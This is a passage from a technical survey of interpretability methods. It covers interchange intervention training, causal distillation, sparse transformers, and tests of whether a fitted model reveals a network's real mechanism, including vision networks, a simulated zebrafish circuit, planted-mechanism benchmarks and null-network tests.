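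Their method generates variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, then measures how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If two networks share a mechanism, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second. The score is near 1 when the method cannot distinguish the networks and near 0 when it can.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks from the same program had high scores, while pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43 and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01. For indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within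 the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

An investigator could build a network known to use the hypothesised algorithm and compare it with the target. A high similarity score would support the hypothesis without a search for a favourable alignment. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the target might use the same algorithm with a different encoding. The method measures similarity with linear maps, so it still makes some assumptions about encoding.

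### Hypotheses that are partly right

Most real alignments score between chance and 100%, but the score is an average, so it doesn't show where a hypothesis fails. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They tested several accounts of what each layer holds. In one account, the model adds X and Y first. If so, when the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 7, swapping in the source's partial sum should give 6 + 4 = 10.

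Accounts in which the three numbers are still separate scored highly up to the fourth layer. By the last of the 12 layers, only the full sum could be located. In the layers between, every account with a partial sum was only partly accurate. The account in which a single variable holds X + Y + Z was perfect in every layer, but it is almost uninformative, because swapping everything that affects the answer is bound to change the answer accordingly.

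Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined the partial accounts into a model that uses different intermediate variables for different inputs, and none for inputs that no account explains. They measured a combined model's strength by how many inputs it assigns to an account with internal structure. Accuracy falls as strength increases, because more structure creates more chances to be wrong. But at every level of accuracy, the combined models explained more inputs than the single models did.

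Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, used failed swaps to improve the hypothesis. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens, each true half the time. A variable for the final answer scored about 78% at one location in the middle of the network. They sorted the inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps succeeded, and the groups differed in whether "A and B" was true.

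The location probably holds only C. If so, a swap fails when the source's C is false and the two inputs differ in "A and B". The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.375, so the expected accuracy is about 81%, close to what they found. Within the group where "A and B" is false, the final answer always equals C, so swaps can't show which of them the location holds. Within the other group, every swap succeeds because the answer is always true. Li, Tan and colleagues added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the whole formula.

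Both methods make the surrogate more flexible because they let the investigator see the results before deciding which inputs a hypothesis has to explain. Li, Tan and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. In the logic task, the classifier could do this from the truth values of A, B and C alone. This gives a rule for where the hypothesis applies that new inputs can contradict, so the claim that it works on those inputs is no longer circular.

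## Training a model to have the hypothesised structure

Alignment search keeps the network fixed and looks for a map that makes the swaps succeed. Researchers can also do the reverse, fixing the map in advance and training a network until the swaps succeed. A related approach is to train a network under a general constraint, such as having few connections, hoping that its mechanism will be easy to understand. Both approaches can produce a new model with the desired structure, but it is less clear what this shows about the original network.

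Success could support any of four conclusions:

- A network of this kind can have the structure.
- The structure costs little in performance.
- The structure helps a model learn, especially from few examples.
- The original network already had the structure.

Only the last of these is about the target network's mechanism, and it doesn't follow from the others. Suppose the target network has memorised a separate answer for each of the 625 possible inputs to the hierarchical equality task with items numbered 1 to 5. An investigator builds a student with variables P and Q, which represent whether the two items in the first pair match and whether the two items in the last pair match, and trains it on the network's answers. The student only has to learn how to judge 25 possible first pairs and 25 possible last pairs, and how to combine the two judgements. It can therefore match the target network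 perfectly after far fewer examples than a student that has to learn 625 separate answers. The structure helps the student because it is part of the task, even though the target network contains neither P nor Q.

### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training. The researcher supplies a high-level model and chooses which units of the network should hold each of its variables. For a base b and a source s, the high-level model's output after a swap, H(b, s), serves as the correct answer for the network's output after the same swap, N(b, s). Training minimises

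loss = Σ ℓ(H(b, s), N(b, s)),

where ℓ measures the mismatch for one pair of inputs. The gradient runs back through both the base run and the source run, so training changes how the network computes the swapped state as well as how it uses it. If the loss reaches zero on every pair, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network.

A toy network in the paper shows how little training this can take. The task is to output "true" when two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Two hidden units compute

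h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and the network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right. The high-level model has one variable for each input, and the alignment matches these variables with h₁ and h₂. Now take the base (0, 1) and swap in the value of h₁ from the source (1, 0). The high-level model combines the source's first input with the base's second input, so it predicts "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5 and outputs "false".

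Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on the swap above, which slightly raised the weights and lowered the threshold. Every swap now succeeded, and the answers to the four ordinary inputs stayed the same. No ordinary input sets the hidden units to 0.45 and 0.5, so getting the ordinary answers right did not determine how the network should respond to that state. Someone who tested only the new network would have found a structure that the training had just put there.

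#### Digits, commands and sentences

In a larger experiment, an image network received a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three the network should output. The training images left out certain digits in certain corners, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, and the test images included these combinations. The alignment matched each digit's identity with one quarter of an early layer.

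| Training | Accuracy on new combinations | Interchange accuracy, familiar images | Interchange accuracy, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by pasting in corners from others | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within the same corner only | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between corners | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

Swaps within a corner made interchange accuracy nearly perfect on familiar images but did not improve performance on new combinations. Swaps between corners did improve it, and they pushed the network to use the same code for a digit wherever it appeared. They also gave the later layers states that no training image could produce, such as the state for a 2 in the top-right corner. Pasting pieces of images together supplied the missing combinations in the input instead, and it worked almost as well without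 any internal swaps. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from training on the missing combinations, whether as images or as internal states.

Only the ordinary network in the table shows what training does without help. Its score of 88.8% on familiar images is weaker evidence of the structure than it looks, because many swaps replace a digit that the network doesn't have to report. Those swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a network could pass them without having the structure. Geiger and colleagues attribute the score to the way convolutional layers keep information about each part of an image in its place.

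Another network took a command and a grid of objects as input and produced the actions for reaching the right object. Swap training raised the share of perfect action sequences from 56% to 74% for new combinations of colour and shape, and from 42% to 66% for new combinations of size and shape. Adding classifiers that predicted the variables from the aligned units raised these figures to 80% and 75%, respectively.

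The last experiment used BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. When the variable was placed in the middle layers or later, swap training brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. Training on recombined sentences also produced nearly perfect answers, but interchange accuracy was very low, whereas pasted images had improved both accuracies in the digit task. So a network can perform a task very well without having the hypothesised structure in the hypothesised place.

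For the grid task, Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that other high-level models and other choices of units were possible, and that the choice of units substantially affected performance. They did not train networks to follow deliberately wrong high-level models, so it is unclear how much of their gains depended on having the right one.

### Causal distillation

In causal distillation, the teacher's own layers supply the structure, so the researcher doesn't need a hypothesis about the task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, compressed a 12-layer BERT into students with six or three layers. An alignment matches layers of the student with layers of the teacher. The training loss adds up four terms with equal weights:

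- the student's error in predicting hidden words in a text
- the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for those words
- the difference in direction between their final-layer activations
- the difference between their predictions after the same interchange intervention on aligned layers.

Standard distillation uses every term except the last. The teacher's parameters stay fixed. In one version, Wu and colleagues added a fifth term, which compares the final-layer activations after the swaps.

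With this version, the six-layer student's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 15.69 under standard distillation to 13.45. Its average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from 75.80 to 77.14, and it answered 71.94% of reading questions exactly right, up from 70.23%. The three-layer student also improved. All three alignments tested, which covered one layer, two layers or all of them, beat standard distillation. The perplexity advantage remained when the researchers used only 15% of the text.

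Wu and colleagues also point out that their students keep 97% of the GLUE score of an earlier distilled model that was trained on over 30 times as much text. The swaps explain only a little of this efficiency, because standard distillation on the same smaller dataset already kept 95%.

These results are good evidence that matching the teacher under swaps helps a student learn. But the study doesn't include a deliberately mismatched alignment for comparison. The swaps may help partly because each one provides another full set of the teacher's probabilities, which are informative whatever the student's structure. The reported results measure how well the student handles language, not how closely it matches the teacher on new swaps. A close match would be evidence about the teacher, since the swaps take place inside it, but it would show only that a few large steps can stand in for the teacher's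 12 layers, not what any step computes.

### Causal proxy models

A causal proxy model imitates a classifier's response to a change in one concept. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, for example from bad service to good. They aimed to predict how the rewrite would change a sentiment classifier's output without access to the rewritten text.

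The proxy starts as a copy of the classifier, with certain units reserved for each concept. Its training loss is

mimic term + 3 × swap term + probe term.

The mimic term penalises any difference between the proxy's output and the classifier's output on the original review. For the swap term, the proxy processes the original review, but its units for service are set to the values they take on another review with good service. Its output should then match the classifier's output on the *rewritten* review. The probe term makes each concept readable from its reserved units.

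The researchers measured error as the distance between the predicted and actual changes in the classifier's scores. For a BERT classifier, the error was 0.74 with the best earlier method and 0.45 with the proxy. The proxy also classified reviews almost as well as the classifier did, scoring 0.69 on a standard scale compared with 0.70.

Wu and colleagues made the same swaps in the original classifier. The error was 0.80, little better than the 0.84 they got by replacing the review with a random one. The swaps therefore worked only after training had moved the concepts into the reserved units. The original classifier might still represent service elsewhere, because they tested only fixed locations and didn't search for an alignment.

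A second kind of proxy has no reserved units. It receives the original review plus a special token that stands for the change, and its error was also 0.45. Both kinds of proxy learn only from the classifier's outputs on original and rewritten reviews, without any intervention inside the classifier, so their success doesn't show whether the classifier keeps each concept in its own place.

The proxy with reserved units explained its own behaviour better than the classifier's, with an error of 0.38 instead of 0.45. Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy in place of the classifier. This is a sensible use of the method because only the replacement needs to have the structure.

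### Structure imposed by sparsity

Some of the same researchers later developed alignment search. Several newer projects impose structure through sparsity, so the researcher doesn't have to propose a high-level model for each task. The researcher only has to assume that a readable mechanism has few parts or connections.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, whose bracket-counting circuit predicted its network's mistakes, trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the share kept to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple Python tasks while the rest of the model was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

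The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects the opening mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described it as a challenge to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models.

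#### Small circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit found by pruning a sparse model may not be the model's mechanism either. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had reported. Drori then applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes for a similar result. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the pruning probably created the behaviour by choosing what to remove.

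In another test, Drori pruned a model 100 times on sentences about a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely on sentences about two people of the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of them. He attributes this to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. He set the removed units to zero, and suggests that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues say their own circuits don't fully pass stricter tests.

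#### Bridges to dense models

To explain dense models that already exist, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a set of bridges. Before every attention step and every MLP, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Besides the ordinary prediction loss, training penalises

- errors of translation in both directions
- any difference from the dense model's final output when the computation starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one
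- any such difference when it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

The mixed runs test whether each model can use the other's intermediate states. With L steps there are 2ᴸ ways to mix the two models, and training covers only the mixtures that switch once. This constrains the models much more tightly than matching outputs does, because they have to agree after every step. But as with single-layer transcoders, they could carry out a step differently.

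In one of two demonstrations, Gao and colleagues edited the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type, translated the edit through a bridge and applied it to a dense model reading a double-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the other, an edit made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

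These edits show directly that the dense model has a direction in its activations that influences its choice of quotation mark. But almost any method of closing strings correctly has to store the type of mark somewhere, so the edits don't show that the dense model follows the same steps as the sparse circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, but that could be because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

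#### Making a trained model sparse

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two finished models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, with a penalty on the number of connections through which attention moves information between tokens. A second term kept the prediction loss close to a chosen target. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible connections and OLMo 0.44%. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo's from 2.25 to about 2.29. For some tasks, circuits had up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

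Making attention sparse thus barely reduces the model's performance. On a letter-copying task, the remaining heads in GPT-2 showed the familiar pattern of induction heads, which suggests that the penalty had removed clutter around an existing mechanism. Draye and colleagues likewise describe sparsity as a way to reveal the minimal backbone behind a model's behaviour, which would mean that the backbone was already there. But they also argue that ordinary training doesn't favour simple algorithms, and that the penalty induces simple circuits. In their toy example, a small model that added two-digit numbers spread information about each token across all positions when trained without the penalty, and used a much smaller circuit when trained with it. The size of that circuit doesn't show whether it is the old mechanism without its clutter or a new one.

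### Detected or created?

One could argue that if a little extra training is enough to produce a structure, the structure was already nearly present. Draye and colleagues modified OLMo by training only a small set of added parameters, and its performance barely changed. Such light training might have failed if the original model had worked in a completely different way.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, but its strength depends on how easily the same training would produce a *wrong* structure. A single step was enough to make the toy network pass every swap. If light training can also move concepts into arbitrary units, or make a model follow an incompatible high-level model, then easy success is weak evidence about the original model's structure. The studies above don't include that comparison.

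A student can also lack a structure that its teacher has. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories, with only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at a time. They then distilled one of these MLPs into a dense one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons. An investigator who inferred the teacher's structure from this student's would wrongly conclude that the teacher spreads each feature over many neurons.

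### A test of the original network

A better test would compare the hypothesised structure with wrong structures that can perform the task equally well. Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, and the hypothesis is that it adds X and Y first. The wrong structures would add Y and Z first, or X and Z first. All three structures are the same size and can compute the correct total, so the task doesn't favour any of them. A structure that couldn't compute the total would do worse in the comparison however the network worked.

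The investigator trains students with each structure on increasing numbers of the network's answers. The investigator should tune all the students equally and start them from random parameters, because a student that starts with the teacher's parameters may inherit its structure. An advantage that disappears as the data grow means that the structure is easier to estimate from little data, but if the advantage remains and the students are well optimised, it is evidence that the structure fits the network's function better. If the network always gives the right total, the students may all do equally well, in which case the investigator has to compare them using the network's mistakes, its full scores or its responses to internal swaps.

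The investigator also intervenes on the original network, without training it any further. Take 2 + 3 + 4 as the base and 5 + 1 + 9 as the source. Swapping in the source's partial sum should give

- 6 + 4 = 10 if the network adds X and Y first
- 2 + 10 = 12 if it adds Y and Z first
- 14 + 3 = 17 if it adds X and Z first.

The search for each partial sum should use the same kind of map with the same number of dimensions, and the final test should use new pairs of inputs. If only the swaps for X + Y succeed, that is good evidence that the network already computed that sum before anyone trained a student. If all three succeed equally, the network may be storing the numbers separately at that point, and the investigator can't tell from the swaps which two it adds first. If the student that adds X and Y first learns best but the swaps for X + Y fail in the original network, the investigator has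 evidence about the network's function but not yet about its mechanism.

No study appears to have run this whole design. Geiger and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks with the same swaps, but with only one high-level model per task. The causal distillation study varied the alignment and the amount of data but did not include a wrong structure. The study of proxy models tested the unmodified classifier only at fixed locations. The bridges have been tried on two edits, with no rival sparse model for comparison. Pîslar and colleagues compared different partial sums inside a GPT-2 that adds three numbers, but they did not train students with different structures to see which learned best from it.

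## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known

Researchers can check an inference from fit to mechanism only if they already know how the target system works. Some therefore test the method on systems they built or can inspect completely, and count how often the best-fitting model has the right structure. Others test it on null networks, where any mechanism they infer is a mistake.

### Vision networks in place of brains

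Neuroscientists often score artificial networks by how well their activations predict recordings from an animal's visual cortex. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) scored networks of very different designs on recordings from macaques. In three of four visual areas, the scores hardly differed (standard deviation below 0.03). Either the designs are about equally good models of the brain, or the score is too insensitive to distinguish them.

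To find out, they replaced the recordings with activations from networks whose architecture they knew. An architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers and the operations they perform. It is not a complete mechanism, because training can lead the same architecture to different computations, but it limits which computations are possible. They used six:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which are convolutional networks and apply the same small filters across the whole image
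- CORnet-S, which is recurrent, meaning that it feeds a layer's output back into the layer
- ViT-B/32, a transformer
- MLP-Mixer-B/16, which alternates between combining information across patches of the image and across features.

Each network was the target in turn, with all six architectures as candidates. The candidate with the target's architecture started from different random parameters than the target, except in the mixer's case, when it was an exact copy of the target.

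Han and colleagues compared two measures of fit. Linear regression predicts each of 3,000 sampled target units from a layer of the candidate, and the score is the median correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out images. The other measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), asks whether pairs of images that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. If X and Y hold the two networks' centred activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, then

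CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| · |YᵀY|),

where |·| is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA has no weights to fit.

For most target layers, regression gave the highest score to the right architecture. But in several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong one scored highest. For ResNet18 it was CORnet-S, so an investigator would have concluded that the target had recurrent connections, which it lacks. Neuroscientists have argued for recurrence in the visual cortex partly on this kind of evidence. In other layers, the right architecture didn't score significantly higher than some of the wrong ones. CKA gave the right architecture the highest score in the same trials, although some wrong ones scored nearly as high.

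Han and colleagues also defined an identifiability index:

index = (right score − mean wrong score) / (right score + mean wrong score).

The index can be clearly positive even when a wrong architecture scores highest. If the right one scores 0.80, one rival scores 0.85 and the other four score 0.50 each, the index is about 0.17. The index measures how selective a score is on average, so an investigator still has to check which candidate scored highest.

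The index was higher for photographs and synthetic pictures of objects than for textures and noise, even in the early layers, which neuroscientists often study with textures and noise. This comparison isn't quite fair to the textures, since there were only 135 of them and about 3,000 images in each of the other sets. Photographs collected from the web worked at least as well as the kind used in training. The index also tended to rise with depth.

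These trials were easier than real ones, because the right architecture was always a candidate. In a harder test, Han and colleagues left out the target's own architecture and tried only to tell whether the target was convolutional or a transformer. The candidates were 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. The two families' scores overlapped in almost every layer. For a ResNet34 target, the families' average scores did not differ significantly in seven layers under CKA and six under regression. For a large transformer target, the counts were seven under CKA and one under regression, so CKA, which has no fitted weights, was not always the more discriminating measure.

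AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. A macaque's visual cortex is not an AlexNet, so matching the score between two copies of an architecture doesn't show that the target has that architecture.

### Does more data help?

Han and colleagues' targets gave the same activations every time, whereas people and animals give variable responses. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test with realistic variability. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements of which of three photographs was the odd one out. For each network, they fitted a linear transformation of its final representation and adjusted the randomness of its choices to match people's. They then generated artificial judgements from each fitted network and compared how well all 20 predicted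 them after fitting new transformations from scratch.

Avitan and Golan tested how often the network that had generated the data also fit it best. It did so less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgements, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. When they added ten more candidate networks, the rate levelled off near 70%. Giving every network's transformation the same number of parameters did not help.

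Estimation error, poor optimisation or chance in the test data must have caused these failures. Approximation error can't have, because the true network could have reproduced the judgements' probabilities exactly with the transformation that generated them. The penalty used in fitting may be partly responsible, because it pulled each transformation towards leaving the representation unchanged, and the networks that had changed most when fitted to people were harder to recover. A true structure can therefore lose to a false one that is easier to estimate, even with millions of observations.

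More flexible transformations predicted people's judgements better but made the true network harder to identify. With the most flexible kind, several networks came close to the best accuracy that the variability of people's answers allows, and none was significantly better than all the others. An investigator who chose the most predictive method would therefore have picked the worst one for identifying the true network.

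Choosing better inputs can help more than adding more ordinary ones. In simulations, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) found that face images chosen to make the candidate models disagree identified the true model more often than random ones did, in all three image families tested. Han and colleagues suggest a similar approach for architectures. For example, testing whether distant parts of an image interact should distinguish a densely connected network from one that uses small local filters.

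### A mapping based on known differences

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) dispute that good prediction must make identification worse. They propose comparing a model with a brain using the strictest class of mappings that can still translate accurately between the brains of different animals. The mappings must be flexible enough to match two animals, but if they are too flexible they may match anything.

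They tried this on a population of AlexNets that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. Linear regression was only moderately good at predicting one network's activations from the same layer of another. The two were much closer to linearly related before each layer applied its activation function, the fixed non-linear step at the end. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid this step, fitted a linear map, and applied the step again. The new mapping predicted better and also distinguished layers better. They measured the latter with

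s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a layer's average dissimilarity to the same layer in other networks, and b is its average dissimilarity to different layers. A strict method that matched individual units scored worse than the new mapping because it didn't recognise the same layer in different networks.

This is good evidence that stricter mappings aren't always better at identification. But a very flexible mapping, a seven-layer network, predicted about as well as the new one and separated the layers less clearly, so too much flexibility still makes identification worse. The test is also easier than the one Han and colleagues ran. It distinguishes layers of one architecture, and doesn't show that the mapping would tell a ResNet18 from a CORnet-S.

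Thobani and colleagues also recommend mapping in both directions. A candidate that contains everything in the target plus many unrelated features can predict the target perfectly, but the target can't predict the extra features. On human brain scans, predicting the models from the brain separated rival models much more than predicting the brain from the models did. The favoured model had also come out best in an earlier study that matched individual units, but Thobani and colleagues repeated part of that study with the same models, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Nobody knows which model of the brain is right, so a larger gap between models doesn't by itself prove that the method chose correctly.

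### A simulated zebrafish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested the inference on a simulated zebrafish larva's 36-unit circuit, in which they know every connection. The fish watches moving stripes and swims to keep its position. Eight units respond to motion seen by one eye or the other, 24 combine these signals, and four command units control swimming and turning.

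The task was to predict the units' activity over the next 256 milliseconds. The fish saw four patterns of motion. Three supplied the training and test data, and the researchers held out the fourth to see whether the models worked on a new pattern. They had a language model write and revise programs, up to 500 in each search, and scored them by their error on the first three patterns. One search was unconstrained, and in the other the language model also received a description of the circuit's wiring.

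The table shows the best model from each search and the median of that search's 50 best models. The first two rows give the mean absolute error, for activity that ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Unconstrained, winner | Wiring supplied, winner | Unconstrained, median | Wiring supplied, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Error on the new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
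| Error in connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |

On the new pattern, the unconstrained winner's error was about 500 times that of the other winner. The medians differ by a factor of only 28, so comparing just the winners exaggerates the typical gap. Selecting by fit can also backfire. The unconstrained search picked its winner for predicting familiar patterns well, but that model's error on the new pattern was about 17 times the median of the top 50.

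Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that accuracy on familiar patterns is a poor guide to the mechanism. The models with the right wiring were more accurate on these patterns, but only by a few hundred-thousandths of the range of activity, a difference that noise in real recordings would easily hide.

#### Recovering the connections

The researchers measured connectivity by calculating how much a slight change in each unit would alter every unit one step later. They averaged the results over 11 states in which all the units were equally active, and compared the table of averages with the true circuit's. The error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

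The unconstrained winner mostly missed the connections from the eight motion units to the 24 that combine their signals. It predicted the 24 largely from their own past activity, which has no such influence on them in the true circuit. It could still predict well because the activity of the 24 is always a fixed function of the activity of the eight, so a model can get much the same information from either group. In recordings of the undisturbed circuit, neither group ever changes independently of the other, just as units A and B always agree in the network with two pathways.

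Some of the other model's success was built in. The description specified which motion units each of the 24 depended on, and that the 24 did not depend on their own past. It also specified which visual signal drives each motion unit, the order in which to update the groups, and that swimming changes how the motion units respond. This is much more than a list of connections, but it didn't include the connections' strengths or signs (excitatory or inhibitory). It is impressive that the winning model recovered the signs and relative strengths correctly.

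#### Only the true wiring

Lueckmann and colleagues supplied the true wiring and did not try a false one, so their experiment shows that a correct structure can help a model generalise, but not that a structure that helps must be correct. A suitable control would shuffle the connections from the motion units while keeping their number and all the other hints the same. If most shuffled wirings worked almost as well on the new pattern, the benefit would come from the other hints or from having fewer connections. If nearly all did much worse, success on the new pattern would be evidence for a particular wiring.

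Work on animals has the same limitation. According to *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2025), the recurrent networks that best fit undisturbed activity poorly predicted the effects of switching cells on or off with light. A model with realistic connections between cell types did better. The light targeted those same cell types, so the constraint was directly relevant to the test. Even a correct wiring diagram may not be enough. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work showing that a wiring diagram often allows many different patterns of activity over time, though recordings from a few neurons can settle which one occurs.

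#### How the true circuit lost

In another comparison, Lueckmann and colleagues gave the true circuit the past activity but set its sensory input to zero. The circuit then predicted worse than a baseline that repeats the last observed activity.

The circuit's equations show why. When the fish is not swimming, each motion unit updates its activity h by

new h = 0.99 × old h + 0.01 × input.

With an input of zero, h falls to about 8% of its starting value after 256 steps. In the simulation the stripes kept moving, so the activity did not decay. If it stayed at 0.5, the true circuit with zero input would predict about 0.04 by the end, while the baseline would still predict 0.5. When the researchers supplied the real input, the true circuit's error fell to rounding error.

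An investigator who compared these predictions without the input would have rejected the right mechanism. But the comparison put that mechanism at an unnecessary disadvantage by treating an unknown input as zero. If the investigator had instead used the equation to estimate the input from two successive values of h, and assumed that it would stay the same, the true circuit would also have predicted steady activity. Investigators of artificial networks can usually record every input, but they can still make this mistake when they fit a surrogate to one component and leave out signals that reach it by another route.

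### Networks with planted mechanisms

Investigators can also build a transformer with a chosen mechanism. A tool called Tracr does this without any training by translating a program into a transformer's parameters. The program is written in RASP, a small language for describing computations that transformers can perform. The resulting transformer provably runs the program, but it looks very different from a trained network because most of its parameters and activations are zero.

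Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with known mechanisms but more realistic parameters than Tracr's. They trained new transformers to copy Tracr's networks by interchange intervention training, which rewards a network for responding as a high-level model predicts when activations from one input are swapped into its run on another. The networks reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, but parts that were supposed to play no role in the mechanism still affected the output.

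Suppose, for example, that the task is to compute 3x + 2, and the high-level model has one variable, V = 3x. A network has three units, A = 3x, B = x and C = x, and outputs A + 2 + B − C. The alignment matches V with A. If the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 4, replacing A's base value with its source value changes the output from 5 to 14, as the high-level model predicts. Tests that swap only A can't detect that doing the same to B alone changes the output from 5 to 8, even though only V affects the output in the high-level model.

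Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped parts outside the planted mechanism. In the resulting networks, swapping those parts or replacing them with their average activations had little effect, but setting them to zero sometimes had a larger one. The researchers acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many in the field consider setting activations to zero unreliable. So even in these networks, whether the mechanism counts as known depends on which interventions one accepts.

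Their collection has 86 transformers, of which 85 carry out programs and one performs a simplified version of indirect object identification. They tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the transformers that carry out programs, and scored each method by how reliably it ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the other methods. One of the three was subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier tests, some of them on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between it and ACDC. The fourth method, a version of edge attribution patching that adds up gradients along a path, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

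The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers planted the mechanisms. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Gradients were unusually small in these networks, perhaps because the researchers trained the networks until every swap succeeded. These two methods might do relatively better on networks trained in the ordinary way.

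### Testing against null networks

Planted mechanisms show whether a method can find something that is there. Null networks show how often it finds something that isn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a Monte Carlo test, which estimates a probability by repeated random draws. The investigator

1. applies the method to the target network and records a measure of fit, T
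2. creates B null networks, for example by giving the target's architecture new random parameters
3. applies the whole method to each null network, including any fitting, and records its fit
4. calculates p = (1 + the number of null networks that fit at least as well as T) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 null networks fit at least as well as the target, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding one to the numerator and denominator keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of null networks. With B null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. This limit matters when correcting for many tests. A Bonferroni correction for testing 12 layers at the 5% level requires a p-value of about 0.004 or less in each layer, which is possible only with at least 239 null networks.

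The paper applies the test to probes in three experiments, each with 100 null networks:

- **Sentiment.** Linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in BERTs with random parameters. The advantage over the random networks did tend to grow in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes identified nouns, verbs and so on from BERT's activations for single words. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and the advantage was much smaller than it looked when compared with always guessing the most common answer.
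- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the places' names. Here the null networks kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and had random parameters everywhere else. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. After the random layers it was still about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

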